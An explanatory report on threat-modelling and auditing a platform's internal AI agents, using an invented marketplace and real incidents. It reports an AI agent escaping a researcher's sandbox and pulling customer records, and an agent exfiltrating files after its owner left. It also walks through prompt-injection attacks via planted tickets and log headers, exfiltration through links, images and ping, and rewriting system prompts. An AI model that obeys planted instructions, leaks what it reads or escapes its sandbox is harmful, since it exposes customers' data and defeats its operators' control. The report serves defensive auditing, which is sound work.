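# Auditing and threat-modelling a platform's own internal AI agents

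## What internal agents do and why their read access matters

An AI agent is a language model that chooses which tools to call, and in what order, to finish a task. A tool is ordinary software, such as a mailbox search or a program that posts replies to support tickets. The model itself only produces text, so it runs a tool by writing a structured request. Companies that run online platforms use agents internally to sort support tickets, search logs, review abuse reports and answer staff questions about company data. Many of these agents can read far more than any one customer or employee can, and strangers wrote much of what they read. An auditor has to establish what each agent can access and how somebody could use that access to harm the platform or its customers.

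*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an agent as a language model combined with tools, credentials and an objective. A credential is a password, key or token that shows a database or mail server that a request comes from an identity with permission to make it. An agent can get that permission in two ways. Under delegated access (or "pass-through"), it acts with only the permissions of the requester, the person or system it is currently working for. Otherwise it has its own identity, often a service account, which belongs to software and has standing permissions.

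According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), developers give service accounts long-lived credentials and embed these in configuration files, and nobody reviews the accounts' permissions afterwards. An agent that runs under such an account has the same problems and is worse because it chooses its actions at runtime from inputs that its developer never saw, and can delegate to other agents.

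### One step of an agent's work

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write a single step as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $f$ is the language model and $p$ is the prompt that started the task. $Tr_{t-1}$ is the record of every earlier action and its result, and $M_t$ is memory that persists across tasks. The output $a_t$ is the next action, either a tool call or a message to the user. The model samples this action, so the same inputs can lead to different actions. Once a tool has run, its result joins the record and the loop starts again.

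An agent's context is the text it works from. Suppose an engineer asks an agent why payments failed at two o'clock. The agent searches the logs and retrieves two hundred lines, looks up the latest software release, and then writes an answer. The log lines, including any personal data in them, are still in its context when it writes.

### First-line and second-line agents

A first-line agent talks to customers or the public, like the chat window on a shop's help page. A second-line agent, or internal agent, works for the platform's own staff or systems and often reads what customers and first-line agents produce.

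"Second-line agent" is a convenient label, not a standard term. It is unrelated to the "second line" of corporate risk management, which means the risk and compliance departments. The literature uses "internal agents" or "first-party agents". *The Internal Blast Radius*, a page by the security vendor Straiker, uses "first-party agents" for agents that an enterprise builds for itself. An article in The Hacker News by another vendor, Wing Security, uses "organizational agents" for agents that many employees share. These terms only partly overlap. A company can build a first-party agent for its customers, and it can buy an organizational agent from someone else, so an auditor who searches for only one term will miss some agents.

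Companies often use AI agents internally. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents. Among 67 systems in production or pilot use, the main users were the company's own employees in 52% of cases, external customers in 40% and other software in 8%. The survey probably over-represents people in the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of prevalence.

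Their interviews are more interesting for an auditor. Teams said they deploy internally first because errors there have lower consequences and human oversight is easier to arrange. That reasoning is sensible for mistakes, since a wrong answer to a colleague usually does less harm than one to a customer, but it is weaker when applied to what the agent can reach. Straiker contrasts a coding agent, which reaches one developer's machine, and a productivity agent, which reaches the apps one user has linked, with a first-party agent that reaches the data warehouse and the production database. Straiker sells defences against this, and its "enterprise-wide compromise in seconds" reads as sales copy, but its ranking of the agents by reach is plausible. Companies give an internal agent so much access because its users are colleagues, which is also why its mistakes usually do less harm.

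### Quayside, an invented platform

Quayside is a hypothetical online marketplace with one million customer accounts, where strangers sell things to each other. It keeps its data in the kinds of stores that *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) lists for a typical company, such as an issue tracker, an internal knowledge base, customer records, a data warehouse, staff chat and email. Quayside has a public chatbot, which is a first-line agent, and five internal agents. Each internal agent initially runs under its own service account.

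| Agent | What it reads | Who wrote that content | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket agent | Support tickets, attachments, chatbot transcripts, customers' order histories | Customers, the chatbot, and anyone who emails the support address | Sets category and urgency, routes the ticket, posts a reply to the sender |
| Log agent | Server and application logs for all accounts | Quayside's software, which copies in text that outsiders choose, such as usernames and search terms | Runs searches, posts findings in a staff chat channel |
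| Abuse agent | Abuse reports, the listings and private messages they concern, linked web pages | The person complaining and the person complained about, either of whom may be hostile | Opens links, labels the report, hides a listing |
| Data agent | The data warehouse (orders, payments, account details) and the internal wiki | Software, staff, and customers through free-text fields | Runs read-only queries, returns tables and charts to any employee who asks |
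| Access agent | Staff requests for access, the staff directory, current permissions | Employees, contractors and their managers | Grants temporary access to a system or passes the request to a human approver |

All five have privileged read access, meaning they can read data that an ordinary user, or the requester, could not read directly. They may also be able to reach more than their formal permissions show. An agent's effective access is everything it can reach, including through other agents, stored credentials, search indexes and memory. For example, Quayside's ticket agent has no permission on the data warehouse, but if it can query the data agent, its effective access includes the warehouse.

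### Least privilege

The rule that an auditor will apply most often is least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, along with other design principles for controlling access to stored information. Quayside's ticket agent needs only the ticket it is handling and the sender's order history. A service account that can open the order history of all one million customers breaks the rule, even if the agent never opens a record it doesn't need.

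Organisations routinely broke the rule of least privilege before agents arrived. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permissions than they needed. These figures describe the systems where companies are now deploying agents, rather than agents specifically.

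Agents also make it harder to state the rule that a program should get only the access its job needs. The developer of a phone app with a fixed purpose can list its permissions once, at installation. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in a project tracker saying that the work is done. Within the tracker, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. When the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions. The permissions an agent needs can't be specified until someone gives it a task, and companies usually issue its credentials long before that.

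Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a principal as the entity that receives permissions, "the unit of accountability", and a protection group as a principal that several different people may use. An agent that serves a whole department under one service account is a protection group. The warehouse's own records show the agent's name against every query, regardless of who asked.

### The confused deputy

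A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) takes the name from a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to that directory. The compiler would also write debugging output to any file a user named. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

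Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. He wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the user and another from its own licence, but no way to specify which one to use when it opened a file. He argued for capabilities, which are tokens that both name a file and carry the permission to use it. A user who names an output file must then give the compiler his own permission to write to it.

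Quayside's data agent can fail in the same way even when no one tricks it. A marketing trainee who has no permission to open customer records asks it to list the ten customers who returned the most goods last month, with their addresses. The agent's service account can read those records, so the agent retrieves the addresses and gives them to the trainee. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes an equivalent case in which a developer with no access to a source code repository asks the company's agent to fetch the code.

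*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the confused deputy problem returns with agents because the party that chooses an action, the user who wanted the task done, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. An agent is arguably a worse deputy than the compiler was. Tymshare's programmers had at least written down the two occasions on which the compiler opened a file, whereas an agent chooses when to open a record based on its context, which outsiders can write to.

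### Instructions hidden in content

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which instructions hidden in content that an agent reads change what the agent does. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), observing that a model which retrieves outside text receives data and instructions in the same form, which blurs the distinction between them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) states that an attacker only needs to be able to place content where the agent will read it, for example in an email, a document or a database record. The attacker needs no access to the user's conversation with the agent. On Quayside, a stranger could open a ticket about a late parcel and add a line telling any automated reader to put another customer's phone number in its reply. The ticket agent would read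 that line alongside its real instructions and might comply.

Siu and colleagues define an attack as a case where the agent follows an instruction from a source with no authority to give it, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Some researchers count any instruction that appears in data as an attack, but Siu and colleagues object that such instructions can be legitimate. Their objection is valid for a support desk, where the ticket agent's job is to deal with instructions from strangers, such as "Please cancel my order." A filter that removed every instruction from incoming tickets would remove these legitimate requests too.

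In a second-order prompt injection, the agent that reads the planted text gets a more powerful agent to act on it. AppOmni, a security company, demonstrated this on ServiceNow's workplace software. Suppose the planted line in the Quayside ticket tells the ticket agent to ask the data agent for another customer's address. The request looks like an ordinary internal one, so the data agent answers it, and the ticket agent posts the address in a reply to the attacker.

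### Why reading is enough

Read access usually carries more risk when it is given to an agent than to a conventional program, because an agent composes each output from its context, which includes everything it has read during the task. Once it has read a customer's address, the address can turn up in any later action that contains text. A reporting program with read access to a payments table prints only the report that its author designed. Reviewers tend to treat read-only permission as harmless, which is a fair first approximation for much conventional software.

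The only other requirement for a leak is an exit, meaning any channel through which something an agent has read can reach someone outside. *Bounded Agents* (2026) names email, messaging and web posting. Christodorescu and colleagues collect several less obvious exits that have worked in practice. In one attack, Microsoft 365 Copilot encoded private data in a link, which sent it to the attacker when the user clicked. In another, the ChatGPT desktop app loaded an invisible image from an address that contained the user's data. In a third, the coding agent Claude Code put secret keys into the name of a server that it looked up with the network command "ping", which it could run without asking for approval. A reviewer who searched a list of permissions for the word "write" would have missed all three.

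Revoking an agent's read permission does little to protect data it has already read. Parkinson and colleagues point out that the information stays in the agent's context after the permission ends, so they treat a session as exposed until the system discards that context. They also stress that the danger comes from combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, which people in the field call the "lethal trifecta". In their example, an agent could read both public and private code repositories, and a malicious instruction in a public one reportedly steered it into publishing the contents of its user's private ones.

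Quayside's ticket agent has all three elements by design, because it reads order histories and strangers' messages and then replies to those strangers. The data agent replies only to staff, but it can have all three as well. Customers wrote some of the text in the warehouse, and if the chart viewer loads images from the web, displaying an answer on an employee's screen can send data outside the company. In the marketing trainee's case, the answer she received was itself the breach, and it required neither a planted instruction nor an outside channel.

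Quayside's data agent lacks what Saltzer and Schroeder call confinement, which means letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. Quayside has given the agent access and has so far relied on the agent's good behaviour to prevent it from releasing what it reads. Many companies reserve their strictest protection tier for administrator accounts and credential stores. The data agent may belong in that tier too, even though it cannot change any data in the warehouse.

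## How internal agents and tools have been attacked

Outsiders have obtained the data behind internal agents and tools by planting text for an agent to read, stealing a credential that software held, or finding an internal tool that its owner had left open to the internet. The eight cases below date from June 2025 to October 2026.

| Target | Date | Way in | Demonstration or real breach |
|---|---|---|---|
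| Now Assist, the agents in ServiceNow's workplace software | November 2025 | Planted ticket | Demonstration |
| An AI model connected to Atlassian's help-desk software | June 2025 | Planted ticket | Demonstration |
| A coding assistant connected to a Supabase database | July 2025 | Planted support message | Demonstration |
| Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for its cloud customers | September 2025 | Planted log entry | Demonstration |
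| Drift, an AI chat agent from the company Salesloft | August 2025 | Stolen tokens | Theft |
| Klue, a sales-intelligence service | June 2026 | Old credential, then stolen tokens | Theft and extortion |
| A sales tool inside WorkOS, a developer platform | October 2026 | Exposed tool with a predictable credential | Real breach, apparently by accident |
| Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform | February 2026 | Exposed tool with a database flaw | Researchers' test on the live system |

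Klue and the WorkOS tool are relevant because they had the kind of access that companies give to internal agents, and attackers could misuse that access without deceiving a language model. Neither the companies nor the press describes them as agents.

### Planted content

The ServiceNow test is a full example of second-order prompt injection. Now Assist lets agents pass work to one another. Aaron Costello, who then led security research at AppOmni, put several agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads and summarises incident tickets. Another can read, create and update records across a large family of tables. Costello created a low-privileged user who could open tickets but could not read other people's. As that user, he opened a ticket and wrote an instruction in its description field to copy in the text of a second ticket, which the user had no permission to read,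 and to find another agent for the job if necessary.

When the administrator set an agent to work on the planted ticket, the agents copied the protected text into the ticket. The low-privileged user owned the ticket, so they could read the text. Costello kept ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection on throughout. In other runs, he got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role, and on a system with email set up, he could send the contents of records outside the company.

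By default, Now Assist agents use delegated access, which means they run with the permissions of whoever starts the interaction. Delegated access worked correctly in this attack but did not prevent it, because the agent had an administrator's permissions while following an instruction somebody else had written. An auditor who learns that an agent uses delegated access still has to ask whose text the agent reads while it holds the requester's permissions.

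ServiceNow's security staff told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and they updated the product's documentation. That answer has some merit, because customers can change every setting involved and the attack works only if the agents' tools run without a person approving each action. The defaults are harder to defend, because ServiceNow automatically groups agents on the same channel into a team and makes them visible to one another. A customer who publishes a harmless agent on the same channel as a powerful one therefore connects them without choosing to. Costello writes that most administrators are unaware of the components that pass work between agents. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, and Costello configured the agents himself, so his test shows that the attack is possible but not how many companies are vulnerable to it.

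The attacker in the ServiceNow test had an account on the system, but someone attacking a public help desk may only need to submit a ticket as a customer. In May 2025 Atlassian released a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to data and tools. A month later, *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025), written for the security vendor Cato Networks, demonstrated an attack through this server. An outsider submits a ticket containing hidden instructions through Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product. A support engineer then asks an AI model connected to the MCP server to process the ticket. The model follows the instructions with the engineer's permissions, reads internal data and writes it into the ticket, where the outsider reads it without having access to the MCP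 server.

Waizel and colleagues found with an ordinary web search that many companies' support portals are open to the public. They also describe a longer attack that they did not carry out. An attacker takes over a business partner's email account and submits a feature request containing hidden instructions. These cause the company's AI tool to comment on every open issue with a link to a fake internal page. An employee clicks the link days later, and the page installs malware. The agent needs only permission to write where employees will read and trust its comments, and it leaks nothing itself.

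Atlassian's general note to customers about these risks does not mention Cato's test. In it, Atlassian calls connecting AI tools to its products "a customer-elected action" and acknowledges that a model can mistake a command in a document for a legitimate one from the user. ServiceNow and Atlassian both leave safe configuration of agents largely to the customer, and an auditor should not expect a software update to remove the problem.

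A third demonstration shows that a planted message can do more damage when the agent reading it has more access than the person who would normally read it. General Analysis considered a developer who uses Cursor, a coding assistant, with the MCP server of Supabase, which provides databases to software developers. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes how the developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains an attacker's instructions. According to Pomerium, another security vendor, a customer using the public support form could only create a ticket and add messages to it. The human support worker could read and answer tickets but had no rights to the sensitive tables, so an attacker who fooled the worker could not have obtained the data that way. Cursor connected under a special role that could run any query on any table,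 and it wrote private data into a text field the attacker could see.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that no customer has reported a leak of this kind. Supabase also denies that its MCP server bypasses row-level security, the database feature that limits which rows each user may see, but Willison's summary says the role Cursor used bypasses those limits entirely. They seem to disagree mainly about wording, since the database enforced its rules and those rules exempt that role. The exemption is what matters to an auditor, and a report that row-level security was on would have been accurate but would have missed it.

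Supabase's engineers wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to obey commands in the results, tested these warnings on weaker models that are easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers to spot dangerous content. Supabase says these steps reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. It also offers a read-only mode, but still considers prompt injection the main concern when that mode is on. A read-only connection would have stopped Cursor from writing the data into the ticket, but not from leaking it through another channel.

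Attackers can plant instructions in data that doesn't look like a message, such as a log entry. Gemini Cloud Assist helps Google's cloud customers understand their logs, much as Quayside's log agent helps its engineers. In *The Trifecta* (2025), researchers at the security company Tenable sent a web request to a program that a mock victim was running on Google's cloud. They put instructions in the request's User-Agent header, the field in which a browser normally identifies itself. Google's logging system recorded the header, as it would for any visitor. The researchers then played the victim and asked Gemini about the log entry. Gemini followed the planted instructions and put a phishing link in its summary. The interface hid the injected text unless the user expanded the details.

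An attacker doesn't need an account for this attack and can send the same request to every public service on Google's cloud, hoping someone asks Gemini about it. The victim doesn't have to open the planted entry, because a general question about why an app is failing for some users could lead Gemini to it.

Tenable argues that an attacker could have had Gemini Cloud Assist query a customer's inventory of cloud resources and put the answers in a link. It did not demonstrate this, and says only that it "should be possible" because Gemini had the permission. A test of another part of Gemini makes the claim more plausible. Google had already restricted the links and images that Gemini could display, so the researchers got its web-browsing tool to request a page from their own server, with a mock victim's saved information in the address. Google has since fixed both problems. It stopped displaying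 clickable links in log summaries, so data can no longer leave that way. Outsiders can still write to the logs, because logs are partly meant to record what outsiders send.

### Stolen standing credentials

An attacker who has an agent's credential can use the agent's access without having to manipulate the agent. Drift is an AI chat agent that businesses connect to other software, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. The connection uses OAuth tokens, which let one application read data in another without anyone logging in again. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Google's threat-intelligence staff and its subsidiary Mandiant, report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that a group they call UNC6395 used stolen Drift tokens to access one company's Salesforce data after another from 8 August to at least 18 August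 2025. The group had the permissions that each company had granted to Drift.

The thieves first ran queries that counted the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and then exported large volumes of these records. One query that Google published retrieves up to 10,000 support cases. The thieves then searched the data for more credentials, such as Amazon cloud keys and passwords, which the investigators think were the main aim. Some customers put credentials in support tickets. Workday, one of the affected companies, advises its customers against this, and after the theft it searched its support cases for any credentials they had included.

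Google's investigators told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Larsen and colleagues reported that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to Drift as compromised. The thieves deleted their query jobs to hide their activity, but the logs remained intact, so victims could still see what the thieves had queried.

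Drift's language model appears to have played no part in the theft, so neither perfect resistance to prompt injection nor a filter on the model's inputs would have helped. The damage depended on what each company had allowed the Drift connection to read, and on the tokens working for anyone who held them.

The Klue theft followed the same pattern ten months later. Klue gathers information about a company's competitors for its sales staff, and customers connect it to Salesforce, the call-recording service Gong and similar systems. Klue said the attacker got in through "a compromised legacy credential associated with an integration service" (quoted in Nudge Security, 2026). According to the security firm Huntress, this was an old, unused testing credential that nobody had disabled (ThaiCERT, *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data*, 2026). The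 attackers used it on 11 June 2026 to enter Klue's back end, where they inserted code that collected customers' OAuth tokens. They then used the tokens to read data in the customers' accounts on other platforms.

Klue detected the breach on 12 June, according to an alert from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms, titled *Klue OAuth Breach and Salesforce Data Exfiltration* (2026). Extortion emails reached Huntress staff on 16 June, and Salesforce cut off the Klue connection the next day. eSecurity Planet's *Klue Breach Exposes Salesforce Data at Cybersecurity Firms* (2026) counts at least nine affected organisations. Several are security companies, including Huntress, HackerOne and Recorded Future. Several victims said the attackers reached only the data available through the Klue connection, not their products or internal networks.

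An internal agent can fail in this way even if its model makes no mistake. Suppose a Quayside engineer builds a prototype of the data agent, gives it a service account on the warehouse, and moves on to the finished version. The prototype no longer runs, so a list of running agents would omit it, but its credential still gives access to the warehouse. The Klue case also shows how little a company may control after giving a supplier a token, since Klue's customers could have managed their own passwords perfectly and still lost the data.

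Two incidents in the months before the Klue theft involved credentials that people had granted so that AI agents could act for them. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), published in April 2026, describes an intrusion into its workspace, where agents produced documents and presentations. At least one employee of the web-hosting company Vercel had connected the workspace to a company Google account and allowed every permission it requested. CX Today's *Vercel Customer Data Breach Highlights CX Risks of “Shadow AI” Tools* reports that the intruder reached Vercel's internal systems through this tool. Vercel was not a customer of Context AI, so a review of Vercel's suppliers might have missed the connection. In May 2026 Mintlify (2026) warned that somebody might have accessed users' credentials for its Slack agent at Composio, the supplier that managed the agent's connections. Mintlify had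 found no sign of compromise in its own systems.

A stolen login can also let an attacker use the agent itself. According to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, researchers at Hacktron found a flaw in July 2026 in Discourse, the third-party software behind OpenAI's public discussion forum. They used Anthropic's Claude to write the code that exploited it, and the attack gave them forum users' login tokens. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. Through an employee's ChatGPT account, the researchers could read files in a private code repository. They had ChatGPT propose a harmless change to a documentation file as proof, and stopped there. OpenAI said that its review found "limited reads" of repository metadata and code changes, and it revoked the tokens and narrowed what forum tokens could do. The researchers acted with the employee's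 authority, which they gained through a public forum that a threat model could easily omit from its list of systems with access to OpenAI's code.

### Exposed internal tools

An AI agent broke into an internal application at WorkOS, which sells login and user-management software to developers. Sales and customer-facing teams used the application, which was ordinary software that drew on customer records. WorkOS announced the breach in *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) and later identified the intruder in *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) as a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped its testing environment. The researcher had been running benchmark tests with ARTEX, a framework in which a person sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out the attack.

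Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) gives details from WorkOS's bulletin. The tool ran on an old internal platform, and its programming interface was reachable from the internet. It accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own machines, which WorkOS's controls had failed to keep out of production. The ARTEX agent first got in on 25 October and extracted records in bulk on 30 October, with no rate limit. By the time an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system, five days after the first access, the bulk extraction had finished.

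The records included business contact details, customers' account histories, excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations with customers. A sales or support agent would need much the same material. WorkOS traced the heavy traffic on its customer database to the tool, so the intruder was evidently using the tool's own connection. Hardy's compiler had the same weakness, because anyone who could call it could use the access its operators had given it. Putting a language model behind that interface would not have changed who could reach the data.

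WorkOS and an outside forensics firm checked the researcher's evidence against the company's logs, found that it matched, and accepted the claim of responsibility. The researcher says the breach was unintended and that they deleted the data without sharing it. Neither the researcher nor WorkOS has publicly explained how the agent escaped. The breach still exposed customer data, and a hostile user of ARTEX could have taken the same route.

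An attacker using ARTEX did something similar in the same week to Chainstack, a company that runs blockchain infrastructure. According to The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026), the attacker entered a monitoring dashboard that Chainstack had set up for testing, put on the internet and left with its default administrator password. The attacker obtained machine credentials from the dashboard's environment that worked in production, and used them to reach customers' names, emails and password hashes. The attacker got in on 26 October, and Chainstack detected the intrusion on 31 October, also five days later. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) cites a case reported by Microsoft in which an ARTEX agent went from searching public code for leaked credentials to stealing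 data in five minutes. A company that relies on an employee noticing unusual traffic will usually detect such a fast attack too late.

Lilli is the exposed tool that most resembles the internal agents at Quayside. The consulting firm McKinsey built it so that staff could chat with an AI model and search more than 100,000 internal documents. In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the security start-up CodeWall says that it gave its attacking agent no login and no inside knowledge. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's endpoints, the addresses at which software can send it requests. Twenty-two required no login. One of these saved users' search queries to a database, and it inserted the names of the data fields into the database command without checking them. This let an outsider write part of the command, an old type of flaw called SQL injection. CodeWall claims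 that within two hours its agent could read and write the whole production database, using the access that Lilli's own software had.

CodeWall lists what the agent could reach, including 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. It says it looked only at what it needed to confirm the flaws. CodeWall reported the flaws on 1 March 2026, and McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints the next day. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up*, judges the flaw credible and the claimed scope "not fully evidenced". That seems right. McKinsey's quick repair suggests the flaw was real, but the totals come from CodeWall's own agent, and CodeWall used the post to recruit customers.

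The Stack quotes Rajat Rai, a security director at the sports platform Dream11, who calls the entry route a set of classic application-security failures "that just happened to reach an AI system". He is more worried about what the attacker could have written to the database, which also held Lilli's system prompts, the instructions that tell the model how to answer and what to refuse. According to CodeWall, an attacker could have changed these prompts with a single request, such as to remove restrictions or to make the model include confidential material in answers that consultants would paste into client documents. CodeWall did not report trying this. If the claim is correct, the attacker would not have needed to plant text in a ticket and hope that an agent read it, because the model would have treated the altered prompts as its owner's instructions in every conversation. An auditor should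 therefore check who can edit an agent's instructions as well as who can read its data.

### Common features and limits of the evidence

Support records were both a way in and a target in these cases. Researchers planted instructions in them at ServiceNow, Atlassian and Supabase, and in each demonstration the data also left through a ticket or field that the attacker could already read. The Drift thieves searched support cases for passwords, and the WorkOS intruder took support discussions. Quayside's ticket agent would be exposed to both planted instructions and theft of support records.

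Most of the systems that released data were responding to requests with valid permissions. ServiceNow's software was responding to an administrator, Supabase's database to a role with full access, and Salesforce to an application that its customers had approved. Even the WorkOS tool accepted a credential it recognised. Lilli is the main exception, because its endpoint required no login. A review that only checks whether access controls are working would have passed most of these systems.

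All four planted-content cases are demonstrations, mostly by companies that sell protection against such attacks, and the researchers chose the configurations. The confirmed thefts, at Drift, Klue and Chainstack, used credentials. Thieves may not bother with prompt injection while a forgotten password or a supplier's store of tokens gives them more data for less effort. Companies may also miss thefts by injection, because an agent that copies a record into a ticket under an administrator's name is doing something it does every day. To recognise the attack, an investigator would need to know what text the agent had read beforehand. WorkOS took five days to notice even an intruder who was not hiding. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and these cases cannot show which matters more. An auditor can cite real losses when asking a company to remove old credentials and close exposed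 tools. For planted content, the auditor can show that the attack works on widely used products, but has no reliable figure for how often anyone has used it to steal.

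## Finding every internal agent and recording it

Klue lost its customers' data through a testing credential that nobody had disabled, and WorkOS lost records through a tool on an old internal platform. A company can't narrow or remove access it doesn't know about, so an audit starts with an inventory of agents. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that almost all practitioners agree the inventory comes first. They want to know which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active.

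The auditor needs both an authoritative record of which agents should exist and a search for those that do, and investigates any differences between the two. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that a company without such a record has nothing to compare its search results with.

### Deciding what counts as an agent

Auditors who define "agent" differently will produce different inventories of the same company. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) requires an agent to have a model, tools and a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and applies this test to both commercial coding assistants and home-made scripts.

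A scheduled script that calls a model usually fails this test. Suppose Quayside runs a script every night that sends the day's tickets to a model and saves the summaries. The programmer fixed every step in advance, so the model's replies don't affect which steps run. If a reply determined which database query ran next, the script would be an agent. The summarising script is still worth an entry, marked as a component, because it reads customer data and a programmer could give it tools with a few more lines of code.

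An assistant built into software the company has bought, such as ServiceNow's Now Assist, is an agent if its model chooses which tools to use. The supplier wrote the code, but the company usually decides what the assistant may read, and an auditor can examine that decision without seeing the code.

An employee's coding agent also passes the test. At a company with 300 engineers, the auditor has to decide whether the same product on every laptop counts as one agent or 300. Microsoft's security software counts each combination of user, device and agent type separately, according to Canale and Soulis. That helps a security team trace a problem to one laptop, but at Quayside it would make five powerful internal agents hard to find among hundreds of nearly identical entries. One entry for each combination of product and permissions is easier to review. A coding agent that an engineer connects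 to the production database, as in the Supabase demonstration, then gets its own entry.

The auditor should write down the definition and date it, because changing the definition can change the inventory even when the software stays the same. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the US tax agency (the IRS) by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a possible case. Government guidance told agencies to list every regression model, a common statistical technique, in 2023 but not in 2024. IRS officials said that such changes may have added or removed entries.

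### Where to look

| Source | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Service accounts and keys | Agents with their own identity, and retired prototypes whose credentials still work | Agents that use an employee's login |
| Application grants | Outside services that staff have connected to company accounts | In-house agents that log in to a database directly |
| Agent-building platforms | Agents made on the platform, including by staff who don't write code | Agents made anywhere else |
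| Tool-server configurations | Tools that an agent can call, even when the agent isn't running | Agents whose tools are part of their own code |
| Code repositories | Home-made agents and scripts that call a model | Bought software, and code that nobody uploaded |
| Network traffic to model providers | Software that is using a model now, whether or not anyone registered it | Models on the company's own machines, and traffic through unfamiliar intermediaries |

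Service accounts are a good place to begin, because an agent on a server needs an identity to read the company's data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that companies create these accounts outside the process that adds and removes staff accounts as people join and leave. An account's name may not reveal that a model uses it, so the auditor should list every non-human identity that can read customer data and ask what software uses each one. Activity logs may not show this. Microsoft states that the logs for Graph, its interface to Microsoft 365 data, record an agent's requests as coming from an application or a user, so an investigator has to combine them with the sign-in logs to tell which requests came from agents.

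A review of service accounts will miss an agent that runs on a person's login. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* repeats a story from Rob Juncker of the security vendor Mimecast. An employee gave a research agent their own credentials, and it copied the organisation's OneDrive files to a cloud storage account. The employee later left, but nobody disabled their login, and the agent kept running until security tools detected the volume of its requests. Juncker didn't name the company, so nobody can check the story, but the same failure can easily happen wherever staff can share a login with software.

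A list of application grants would have shown Drift at its customers and Context AI at Vercel. The list shows each service's permissions, but it may not show whether the service contains a model. Agent-building platforms can hold surprisingly many agents because each takes little effort to make. Obsidian Security's *Agentic AI Threats* (2026) describes an enterprise that discovered 377 Microsoft Copilot agents, none of which appeared in its architecture diagrams. Obsidian sells such assessments and doesn't name the enterprise.

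Configuration files for MCP servers can reveal an agent that is switched off. Some are in an employee's user profile and others are inside individual projects, so searching only profiles will miss tools, a gap Canale and Soulis acknowledge in their own detector. An earlier version of the detector also mistakenly reported leftovers from GitHub's command-line coding agent on a laptop that didn't have it, because a different GitHub product had started using the same configuration folder. In code repositories, the auditor can search for model providers' software libraries and for settings that redirect model requests to another address. A match shows that somebody wrote the code, but the auditor still has to find out whether it runs.

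Network logs show that a machine contacted a model provider but not which program did so, so an approved application and an unapproved script that use the same provider look identical. Canale and Soulis tested whether a program's behaviour on the machine could identify it instead. On one Windows laptop, they ran 12 simulated agents and 9 harmless tasks, three of which were copies of the agents that contacted an ordinary web service instead of a model. A rule that flagged any program with an encrypted connection and a command shell wrongly flagged 4 of the 9 harmless tasks, including a routine software installation. Their own detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known model provider, flagged none of the harmless tasks and found each agent in most runs. They warn that these figures overstate the detector's accuracy, partly because they had corrected it after seeing its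 errors on some of the same tests.

A scan can also miss an agent that connects to its model only intermittently. One simulated agent called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. Of 40 scans at random moments, 15 detected it. If every scan has that chance of success and the agent keeps working, five scans will find it about nine times in ten. A single scan that finds nothing on the day of the audit is therefore weak evidence that a laptop has no agents. Repeated scans don't help when an agent's code routes its model calls through an unknown intermediary, because the detector missed that kind of agent in every run. Quayside's five agents run on servers, where the company can log connections continuously, so brief activity is less of a problem than on laptops.

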